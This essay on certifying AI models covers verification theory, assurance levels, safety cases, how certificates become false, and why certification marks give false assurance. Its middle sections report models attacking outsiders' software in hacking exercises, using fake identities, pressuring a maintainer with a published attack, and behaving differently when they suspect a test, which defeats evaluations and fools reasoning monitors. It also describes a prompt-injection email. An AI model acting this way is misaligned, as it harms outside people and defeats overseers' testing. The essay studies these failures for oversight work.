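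An assessor who may answer "unknown" can avoid any wrong verdict. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (2026) describes a working example in engineering. A language model proposes designs, such as drones or electrical equipment, and a separate program calculates from fixed inputs whether they meet the goal. In the experiments, this program never certified a physically impossible goal. It certified 44 of 50 feasible goals when Google's Gemini proposed the designs and 33 when Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did. Most of the difference came from cases that ended without a verdict because Llama failed to resubmit a corrected design. When the language model itself supplied the quantity being certified, one of 25 cases produced a false certificate.

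A scheme that avoids wrong verdicts by sometimes answering "unknown" will leave some good designs without a certificate. Assessors should publish how often they reach a verdict, because one who always answered "unknown" would never be wrong. The scheme also works only for properties that somebody can calculate, such as whether a drone can lift its load.

### Larger claims from the same theorems

Some papers draw broader conclusions from Rice's theorem of 1953, which extends Turing's result. It states that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns what a program computes, then no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that "no effective verifier can certify safe behaviour over the full input domain." That conclusion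 is too strong, because Rice's theorem rules out only a single verifier that works for every program. It is still possible to prove something about one program over all its inputs, as with the program that always prints "No". The paper also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that some AI systems may be safe even though a given formal framework cannot prove it. That may be true, but it doesn't show that M is one of those systems.

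Buono (2026) makes a still larger claim in *Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model*, a paper on the theory of computation. Its main example is the P versus NP problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Buono argues that a "Double Bind" stops anyone from formally verifying either a yes or a no answer within the standard theory.

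The argument starts from SAT, a logic puzzle. A fast program for SAT would yield fast programs for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions computers can quickly check. Buono infers that certifying one fast SAT program would implicitly create a general procedure for deciding a property of programs, a procedure that Rice's theorem rules out.

This inference fails. A proof that one program solves SAT quickly would show that fast programs exist for the other problems. It would not provide a general method for deciding whether any given program is fast, and only such a method would conflict with undecidability. The argument also seems to rule out results that mathematicians have already proved, such as that no program can work out the winner of every chess position on boards of unlimited size in polynomial time. That result covers every possible chess program, and this chess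 problem is linked to a whole class of equally hard problems in much the same way as SAT is.

Buono accepts that people can certify a single algorithm, such as the sorting algorithm Quicksort. M is also a single object, with one set of weights. So even if the Double Bind were correct, it would not by itself rule out a certificate for M.

### Five meanings of a pass

The word "pass" could stand for at least five statements about M. They run here from the strongest to the weakest:

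| What a pass means | Is it coherent? | Can an examiner check it? |
|---|---|---|
| M is safe in every use | Yes, once somebody defines the harms, but false of any useful model | She can disprove it with one example and cannot confirm it |
| M's risk is acceptable in listed uses | Yes, if somebody has set a limit for each use | Partly. She can measure common failures, but rare failures and deliberate attacks need judgement |
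| M lacks a named ability | Yes, if the certificate names the task, the tools and the level of success | One success disproves it. Failed attempts support it only as far as the testers' skill and effort go |
| M passed a named test | Yes | Yes, by repeating the test on the same version |
| M's developer follows its stated procedure | Yes, if the procedure is specific | Mostly, from records and interviews, unless the developer hides something |

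The statements are ordered by how much a member of the public would learn about harm from each one. A stronger statement does not always imply the weaker ones. For example, a system built on M could pose an acceptable risk in a hospital because of its filters, even though M itself has a dangerous ability.

The statements an examiner can check most completely are the least informative. A buyer may be certain that M passed the October 2026 edition of a test and still have no idea whether to let M handle patients' records. For model M alone, the most useful statement an examiner can support with evidence is that M lacks a named ability. For a product such as the hiring tool T, it is that the risk is acceptable in the listed uses. Both statements require more judgement than certifying a kettle does, and a certificate should name who made that judgement.

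### Grading the evidence

Instead of a bare verdict, an auditor could state how sure she is. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers. Their cost estimates are very rough:

| Level | Time and cost | What an auditor might conclude | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | She found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment |
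| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | She reproduced the company's tests, and it followed its own release procedure | Problems outside her samples; long-running concealment |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with her monitoring tools |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company has kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Completely new methods of evasion |

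They recommend the limited level as a minimum for frontier AI and the moderate level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they judged the two highest levels not yet feasible, but thought they might become so in 2027 if large investments began soon.

These levels grade the evidence, not the safety of the model, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A buyer who saw "Level 3" on a website could easily mistake it for a safety rating, so the level would have to appear next to the auditor's conclusion.

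Some industries also grade how much protection a system needs. Carmakers use safety integrity levels, which set stricter requirements for a part whose failure would be more dangerous. Feakins and colleagues see the AI companies' capability levels as a possible equivalent, but point out that integrity levels are usually based on industry standards, whereas the companies set their own capability levels under voluntary commitments.

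### Several small certificates

An authority could also replace a general pass with several narrow ones. One certificate might state that M cannot carry out a particular kind of attack, another that T ranks men and women equally within a published margin, and a third that outsiders failed to steal the weights. Each claim is definite, and if one turns out to be false, the others can remain valid.

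Amo Alonso and Pavone suggest basing such certificates on guarantees that, unlike benchmark scores, hold for any distribution of prompts and come with explicit conditions under which they can fail. So far, these guarantees cover only single parts or features of a model, and extending them to a whole system is still a proposal.

Narrow certificates do not add up to a broad one. If each of 20 certificates has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is about 36 per cent. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat may still do harm when software connects it to tools and lets it work for a long time. They also warn that an auditor may examine a company's best-behaved public product and miss an internal model with much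 broader permissions.

### Arguments that a system is safe enough

A safety case tries to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The new UN rules for driverless cars require one. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage AI companies to adopt it and to consider using it themselves to check compliance with future regulation.

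Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety argument for a frontier model. Its main claim is that the system does not lead to a catastrophe. They identify two events that could make this claim false: the model helps somebody with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it only pretends to share its developer's aims. For each event, the developer describes the controls during development, at release and afterwards, and provides evidence that they work. A reader who doubts the conclusion can find the step that seems weak. A reader who thinks of a third kind of catastrophe can easily see that the argument doesn't cover it, which would not be visible in a certificate that gave only the verdict.

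Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases harm people's thinking and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Safety engineers have a similar worry about "paper safety", in which a company writes a safety case to confirm a decision it has already made. Feakins and colleagues reply that developers with a good safety case gather evidence from the start of a project. They think much published work on AI falls short because its case for safety is that tests found nothing wrong with a finished model. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and test flights are only part of the evidence.

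A safety case can be long and full of probabilities, but it still has to end in a yes-or-no decision. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for frontier training runs show how this can work. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, says that someone from another team must look for holes in the safety case and write a dissent, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run.

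The written dissent is a sensible protection against safety that exists only on paper, though everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Under its guidelines, OpenAI must be ready to pause every training run that depends on a safety case if somebody finds a new problem, such as a security flaw, that could invalidate the case.

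## How a true certificate becomes false

OpenAI's guidelines accept that a good safety case can stop being true, and the same can happen to a certificate even if the examiner made no mistake. Somebody may change the product after the examination, or its surroundings may change. The model may also have recognised the test and behaved better than it does in ordinary use, in which case the certificate describes the test correctly but has been wrong about ordinary use since it was signed.

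### A different model under the same name

Companies often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little more on their own examples. This can undo much of the developer's safety work. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues used ten harmful examples and less than $0.20 to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo follow almost any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the model's refusals, though to a lesser extent.

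The effects of fine-tuning can also spread to unrelated subjects. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. When they asked it selected questions that had nothing to do with code, it gave hostile or harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time, whereas the original model gave none. GPT-4o is old now and newer models may be less affected, but an examiner would have to test a fine-tuned copy to find out.

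Developers also update models, sometimes without changing the name. In May 2026, about a month after Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that, in 3 of 10 attempts, this checkpoint broke through a simulated computer network that no model had beaten before. A certificate stating that "Mythos Preview" could not do this would have become false within weeks. A certificate that identified the exact file of weights would have stayed true, but it would not have covered the new checkpoint.

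A new version can be better or worse than the one before. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises for AISI. Each exercise had a permitted target. The researchers counted how often a model instead tried to plant harmful code in software that belonged to somebody outside the exercise:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider | Main reason in its written reasoning for holding back |
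|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |

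Anyone who relied on GPT-5.5's clean result when GPT-6 Astra came out would have been badly misled. AISI tested Astra before its release, as UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes. But outside examiners do not always get to test a new version in time. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release.

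The two models that attempted no attacks also deserve different amounts of trust. Opus 5.5's stated reasons for holding back were mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an online account. That obstacle disappears if a customer connects GPT-5.5 to an existing account. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that such models could attack more often where attacking is easier.

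### From drafting emails to sending them

Tools can make a model more capable without any change to its weights. According to techUK, a British trade association, an AISI report found that models that can search or run code are becoming more useful for designing biological materials. Instructions can also change how a model behaves. In a simulated replay of a real incident, AISI's researchers added 16 statements to Mythos 5's notes indicating that its target was a real person and that it was on the real internet. Mythos 5 continued its attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. That one section prevented most of the attacks, and someone tidying up the notes later could easily delete it.

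Permissions can matter even when the model's output stays the same. Suppose a letting agency uses an assistant, P, built on model M, to answer tenants' emails. P drafts each reply, and an employee reads it and decides whether to send it. An examiner finds that 1 draft in 200 contains a serious error, such as promising a refund the tenant is not owed, and that employees catch 95 per cent of these drafts. About 1 email in 4,000 therefore goes out with a serious error. The examiner certifies that P's emails meet a limit of 1 in 1,000.

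The agency handles 400 emails a day. P writes two bad drafts a day, and one bad email gets through about every ten days. In the spring, the agency lets P send its emails directly. M's weights and P's instructions have not changed, and the drafts are no worse. But two bad emails go out every day, 20 times as many as before, and the error rate is five times the certified limit.

The examiner's count of bad drafts is still correct, but her conclusion about the emails is now false because it depended on an employee who no longer reads them.

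Letting P send emails also allows failures that hardly mattered when it only drafted them. A fraudster could email the agency with a hidden command asking P to forward another tenant's file. An employee would probably have noticed such a draft and deleted it, but P could now send the file before anyone looked. P could also carry on a correspondence by itself, with each email depending on the last, but the examiner tested only single drafts.

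In a similar case involving software, a volunteer maintainer of the programming library matplotlib rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent. The agent then published an article attacking him personally to pressure him into reversing the decision (Anthropic, 2026). If the agent had needed someone's approval to publish, the article might have remained a draft.

A certificate for P should therefore list what P may do without approval. The agency could also expand P's permissions gradually, for example by letting it confirm appointments on its own while an employee still approves anything involving money.

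### When the surroundings change

The certificate could have become false even if P had only ever written drafts. Employees who have read thousands of good drafts may start to skim them. If they catch only half of the serious errors, 1 email in 400 goes out with a serious error, and P no longer meets its limit. Nobody has changed a setting, so a search through P's software would not reveal the problem.

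A connected product can change too. Suppose P has access to the agency's calendar, and the calendar's maker adds a button for paying contractors. P's existing login may now let it spend money, although neither the agency nor P's maker decided that it should.

Anthropic's tests include an example of a wrong assumption about a model's surroundings. In four incidents, its models attacked real outside systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. An assessment of how safely a model hacks inside a sealed network is weak evidence of how it will behave when the network is open to the internet.

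People also learn to get more out of a model. Ten specialists might fail to get M to complete an attack in October, and software published in January might then help M complete it. A certificate that describes the specialists' attempt would still be true, but readers should no longer infer from it that M lacks the ability. A new trick for getting past a filter has the same effect on a certificate for the filter.

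### When the model recognises the test

Like Volkswagen's diesel cars, a language model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. This problem, called evaluation awareness, is worst in tests of conduct, which check whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance. UK AISI calls this "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing what a model can do.

If a model recognises that it is being tested, the measured rate can be too high or too low. A model that takes its targets for simulations may attack them more freely than it would attack real ones. In 89 per cent of AISI's simulated runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, so its measured rate of 32 per cent may be too high. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave more carefully than usual, which would make the measured rate too low.

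The best evidence of how a true certificate becomes false comes from Claude Mythos 5. UK AISI reports that in July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, having deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In ten of those runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software and used invented identities to push for the code to be accepted. The attempt failed, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

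Anthropic had already found that one of its own four incidents involved Mythos 5. In September, Anthropic concluded that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It attributed this to a gap in its testing rather than to the model recognizing tests. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the situation was real, and it has since added one.

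Such audits can still be useful. In an experiment by Anthropic, an auditor working with an automated assistant correctly distinguished three models that sabotaged their work from two that did not. But the saboteurs did not try to hide it, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an audit would catch a model that behaves well only when it suspects one.

### Two readings of one incident

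On 23 October, Anthropic and AISI each published an analysis of the worst run in AISI's exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the company's part of the work. Both teams replayed the run without real internet access, changed some of the information the model saw, and tried other models in its place.

When Anthropic replayed the run from early on, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). Newer models, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, began it between 0 and 13 per cent of the time. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped. Its September study provides some evidence for this, since extra training on good conduct reduced biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task.

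AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked much less in its 100 simulated exercises, but it does not accept this as proof of better training. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that its conduct might be under test in only 2 per cent of those runs, while the newer models' reasoning did so far more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents how to interpret the drop in attacks as the main disagreement between the two analyses. Training could have made the models both better behaved and better at spotting tests. AISI's caution is still the safer basis for a certificate, because a certificate is supposed to show how the model will behave when nobody is testing it.

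The result of a replay also depends on where it starts. AISI began its replays of the incident when the model was about to submit the harmful code. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 often continued, even in versions where they answered, when asked directly, that it would harm a real person. Of the models in that comparison, only Opus 5.5 never continued, and AISI thinks this may be partly because it suspected a test. When Anthropic replayed Mythos 5 from the middle or end of the attack, the model stopped by itself only 2 per cent of the time. A model can therefore be unlikely to start an attack but likely to finish one that is under way, and a certificate that reported only how often it starts attacks would omit this risk.

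### How much a suspicious model can hide

Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *a* of its runs. It misbehaves at rate *r*<sub>s</sub> when it suspects one and at rate *r*<sub>u</sub> when it doesn't. The examiner measures a mixture:

> measured rate = *a* × *r*<sub>s</sub> + (1 − *a*) × *r*<sub>u</sub>

A model might never misbehave when it suspects a test, but misbehave 20 per cent of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of the examiner's runs, she will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.04 × 20 per cent, or 0.8 per cent. If it suspects a test in only 5 per cent of its ordinary work, its rate there will be 19 per cent.

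UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its conduct in 96 per cent of cases in a UK government evaluation. At that rate, the model would show no sign of suspicion in only about 40 of 1,000 runs. If it passed all 40, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about 7.5 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for 1,000 runs without a failure. Even in those 40 runs, the model might suspect a test without writing it down.

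Anthropic has tried to get around this by inspecting the model's internal signals. In 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the signals suggested that awareness of a test had influenced a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The complaint is fair, because an examiner would need both *r*<sub>s</sub> and *r*<sub>u</sub> to correct her result, and a count of suspicious transcripts gives her only *a*.

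The damage also depends on whether the model thinks its ordinary work is real or a test. If it always suspected a test, its good behaviour in tests might carry over to real use. But aiming for permanent suspicion would not be safe, because Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people while describing them in its reasoning as part of a simulation.

### Three ways to end a certificate

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release can no longer be the main means of control. It recommends releasing models in stages, watching them in use, handling incidents and renewing authorisation repeatedly. In a certificate, much of this would come down to the expiry clause, which can rely on a date, on changes to the product, or on incidents:

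| The certificate ends | What this catches | What this misses |
|---|---|---|
| After a fixed period | Gradual or unnoticed changes, including better attacks and careless reviewers | Anything that goes wrong before the date, and a model that recognises the new test too |
| When the product changes | Fine-tuning, new versions, new tools and wider permissions | Changes in the surroundings, and changes that nobody reports |
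| After an incident | Failures that the examiner did not think to test for | Failures that nobody notices, and the harm done before somebody does |

A fixed period of validity is the easiest limit to enforce, because nobody has to prove that anything went wrong. If a certificate becomes false at a random moment and nobody notices until the next examination, it stays in use for half the period on average. That is three months for a six-month certificate, but two years for the four-year certificate that a notified body may issue under the AI Act. Six months is probably a sensible maximum for a frontier model at the current pace of development. Much shorter periods would be impractical, since even a limited audit takes weeks to a few months. The renewal also has to use new tests, or it will mostly confirm that the model can still pass the old ones.

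Change triggers work well for weights, since comparing files reveals any change. They are harder to write for instructions, which a company may edit every day. Ending the certificate after every edit would make it impossible to keep, but ignoring edits would let a company delete an instruction that prevented harmful behavior. A reasonable compromise would be to rerun automatic tests after each edit and call in the examiner if the results worsened by more than an agreed margin. Any new power to send, spend, delete or publish without approval should require a new examination before the company switches it on.

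Incident triggers work only if somebody finds the incident. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company's first search missed it, and it was found only in August. A certificate would have stayed in force for seven months on a false record. Automatic monitors may also miss incidents. Anthropic found that a monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed Mythos 5's attack in the company's own exercise, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the situation as not real. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did much better.

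The definition of an incident should cover serious unauthorised attempts as well as proven harm. A trigger that required proof of harm would not have applied to the AISI case, where the attack failed. But an attempt made with the filters switched off doesn't show that the filtered product is unsafe, and Anthropic says its normal safeguards would have flagged this one immediately. The fair response would be to suspend any certificate for the model's own conduct and have the examiner quickly check whether the product's filters would have stopped the attempt.

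The three triggers cover different failures, so a certificate should use all of them. For the letting agency's assistant, the clause might read:

> This certificate covers product P with the weights, tools and permissions listed in the annex. It ends on 20 April 2027, or earlier if the weights change or P gains a permission not listed in the annex. The institute will suspend it if P, or another product with the same weights, makes a serious unauthorised attempt, or if someone demonstrates a new attack that P's filters do not stop. The holder must report any such event within seven days.

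The FRONTIER Act also sets a seven-day deadline for a verifier's supplemental report. Unlike those reports, a suspension should be public at once, because the person who most needs to know about it is an employee deciding whether to trust P's drafts.

### Withdrawing a certificate from a public file

If M runs only on its developer's computers, withdrawing a certificate can have a quick effect. The developer can switch off a function, strengthen the filters or return every customer to an older version. Companies that built products on M still have to learn of the withdrawal, so the institute would need a register that their software could check automatically.

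If the developer has published M's weights, people may have thousands of copies, and nobody has a list of them. The institute can withdraw the certificate but cannot recall the copies. A faulty kettle eventually wears out even if its owner ignores the recall, whereas a copied file works as well in ten years as it does today. Some people will also have fine-tuned their copies, so those versions may never have matched the certified weights.

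Withdrawing the certificate would still be worthwhile. Hospitals, banks and public bodies would have a reason to replace M, and websites that distribute models could stop offering it or attach a warning. These measures would influence careful users but do very little to stop a criminal who wants M because of the fault that led to the withdrawal.

An examiner should therefore apply a stricter standard to a model before its weights become public. She should assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, fine-tune the model and connect it to better tools, and she should test it in that condition as well as she can. If she would pass the model only because she could withdraw the certificate later, she should refuse to certify it for public release, even if she would certify the same model to run on the developer's own computers.

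## How certificates create false assurance

A certificate gives the result of an examination, but most readers want to know how likely the model is to be safe. To work that out, they would need to know how many submitted models are unsafe and how many of the unsafe ones pass.

Suppose developers submit 100 models and 20 of them are unsafe. The test passes 95 per cent of the safe models and 30 per cent of the unsafe ones, so 76 safe models and 6 unsafe ones get a certificate. About 7 per cent of the certified models (6 out of 82) are then unsafe. The test is worth running, because that is lower than the 20 per cent among all submitted models. But a buyer who reads the word "certified" probably expects the risk to be lower than 7 per cent.

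If developers find out what the test contains, they can train their models to pass it without making them any safer. If 80 per cent of unsafe models then pass, 16 of them get a certificate along with the 76 safe ones. About 17 per cent of certified models are then unsafe, which is close to the 20 per cent among all models. The certificates look the same as before, and because the pass rate has risen from 82 to 92 per cent, the examiner may even conclude that models are improving.

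Both figures come from Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief:

> odds that a certified model is unsafe = odds before the test × (share of unsafe models that pass ÷ share of safe models that pass)

Before the test, the odds that a model is unsafe are 20 to 80, or 0.25. A pass on the original test multiplies those odds by 30/95, or about 0.32. Once developers train for the test, a pass multiplies them by 80/95, or about 0.84. If safe and unsafe models passed equally often, a reader would learn nothing from a pass because the odds would not change.

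The share of submitted models that are unsafe depends on who applies. If a voluntary certificate attracts weak developers, so that half of the submitted models are unsafe, 24 per cent of certified models are unsafe even with the original test. A buyer would be less likely to get an unsafe model by choosing at random from the first 100 models.

### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

Something similar happened with the "trust" seals that websites began to display in the late 1990s. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without the seal of TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, in a sample of about half a million popular sites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company that Edelman advised. Its software entered a new email address in each web form it found and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered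 and checked them for spyware.

By these measures, 5.4 per cent of the sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the sites without it. Sites with the seal were still more likely to be untrustworthy when Edelman allowed for popularity, and when he compared only sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

TRUSTe charged sites up to $7,999 a year, relied mainly on what they reported about themselves, and withdrew only two certificates in its first ten years. A competing privacy seal, BBBOnLine, required sites to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only about 1 per cent of the sites with that seal (3 of 287) were untrustworthy, though with so few sites the advantage could be due to chance. The stricter checks caused a backlog, and BBBOnLine eventually stopped accepting new applicants.

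TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12 per cent of applicants did not earn its certificate and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Those changes are a real benefit if they were important. The failure rate is weak evidence that the certificate is reliable, because a test can fail many applicants without separating good from bad. In the example above, the test that developers have trained for still fails eight models in 100, and four of those are safe.

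A better defence of TRUSTe is that its rules did not cover most of what SiteAdvisor measured. A site called Maxmoolah had the seal, and a tester who gave it an email address received 485 messages a week. But TRUSTe did not limit the number of emails, and the site's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses. The seal may therefore have been correctly awarded under TRUSTe's rules, but it would still have given false assurance to a visitor who thought it meant she could safely enter her address.

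TRUSTe's members also became less trustworthy over time. None of the 28 sites on its list in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 on it in January 2006 were. Edelman judged the earlier members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate. One explanation is that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which less trustworthy sites could then buy. A voluntary AI certificate might well follow the same pattern, since the most careful developers would probably apply first.

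### Auditors chosen by the factories

An examiner who depends on her clients for work has a reason to let unsafe products pass. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The rules looked strict, since a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report.

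Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, sent independent engineers to repeat the measurements that auditors had reported for polluting plants. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants were above the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the engineers found that 59 per cent were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with about a fifth of the engineers'. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, less than the measurements would normally cost, so some auditors had probably not taken them.

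The team then ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers chose the auditor at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers rechecked a random fifth of these readings without warning. In the second year, more accurate auditors also earned more.

Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the arrival of better firms doesn't fully explain the change. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants improved most, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out about their pollution.

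A reform like this would therefore make AI certificates more reliable, because fewer unsafe models would pass and developers would have a reason to submit fewer of them. If the share of unsafe models in the first example fell from 20 to 10 per cent, about 3 per cent of certified models would be unsafe.

The researchers tested the changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. But the old system already limited how long a plant could keep its auditor, so such a limit is not enough by itself. An agency that licensed AI verifiers could copy the whole package by assigning them to developers, paying them from a levy on the industry and having a second team repeat some of their tests. Repeating a test would expose an invented score but not a poorly designed test. Poor tests are a harder problem for AI than for pollution, because the engineers in Gujarat had instruments that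 measured what the regulator cared about.

### Audits that few employers published

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when a law requires an examination but no particular result. Employers may not use an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, and they must publish information about the audit (Mayuga, 2025). For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and legally required notices to applicants from 13.

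The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it gives employers a lot of discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. An applicant who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring the law.

The published audits are hard to interpret too. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116, including audits from about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. Each audit compares how often a tool favours people from different groups. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, but the city sets no limit. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, and the law did not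 stop anyone from using those tools.

Even so, people treated the audits as verdicts. When the law took effect, news reports described it as making companies prove that their software was not racist or sexist. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", including some for which it did not know the race or sex of most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. Another audit used scores from a random number generator instead of the tool's scores for real people, so its results reflected the generator more than the tool. An employer may also rely on an audit that pools data from several companies and may not include its own applicants.

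A firm could sell a hiring tool in New York, comply fully with the law, and publish an audit from which applicants would learn almost nothing about their own chances.

### Why certifiers publish only a pass

In all these cases, the public would have learned more from the measurements than from the certification mark. Certifiers often have detailed results but don't publish them, and economists explain this in two quite different ways.

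*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that a certifier without competitors may earn most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimum standard. Suppose, for example, that product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers pay whatever quality they expect. A certifier that publishes exact scores earns most by charging 25. Only products above 50 are worth certifying at that price, so half of the sellers pay, and the certifier earns an average of 12.5 per product on the market. If it instead gives every applicant the same mark, and buyers assume that unmarked products are worthless, all the sellers will pay nearly 50. The certifier earns about four times as much, but buyers can no longer tell a product of quality 5 from one of quality 95.

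Edelman thinks TRUSTe's low standards fit this prediction. But the result assumes that each seller's quality is fixed. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that if makers can choose how much to invest in quality, a certifier must reveal some information to give them a reason to invest. Lizzeri also finds that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. That is an argument for having several AI verifiers, but competition helps readers only if they can tell an honest certifier from a lenient one. The auditors in Gujarat also competed, and they did so by offering their customers leniency.

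The other explanation, from *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen 2018), assumes that the certifier measures quality perfectly and wants only to inform the public. It may still do best to publish a simple pass, because exact scores put off mediocre applicants. No company wants to pay for a label showing that it barely passed. If the label shows only a pass, a mediocre company gets the same mark as better ones and is more willing to apply.

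Take the same products, and suppose that applying costs a seller as much as 40 points of quality would earn it. Using the formulas in *Coarse Grades*, the schemes compare like this:

| What the certifier publishes | Which products apply | Average squared error in buyers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | Those above 80 | 427 |
| A pass for anything above 50 | Those above 50 | 208 |
| A pass from 40 to 80, and exact scores above 80 | Those above 40 | 107 |

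With exact scores, buyers know the exact quality of the best fifth of products but can only guess at the rest. A pass mark of 50 gives them less information about the best products but lets them separate the better half from the worse half, which improves their estimates overall. The mixed scheme improves those estimates further in this example, though a plain pass is best for some other distributions of quality.

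However, a plain pass has an advantage over exact scores only if applying is expensive. If applying cost only 10 points, exact scores would reduce the error to about 7, while the pass mark of 50 would leave it at 208. A frontier developer with billions in revenue could easily afford an examination, though it might worry more about delay and secrecy.

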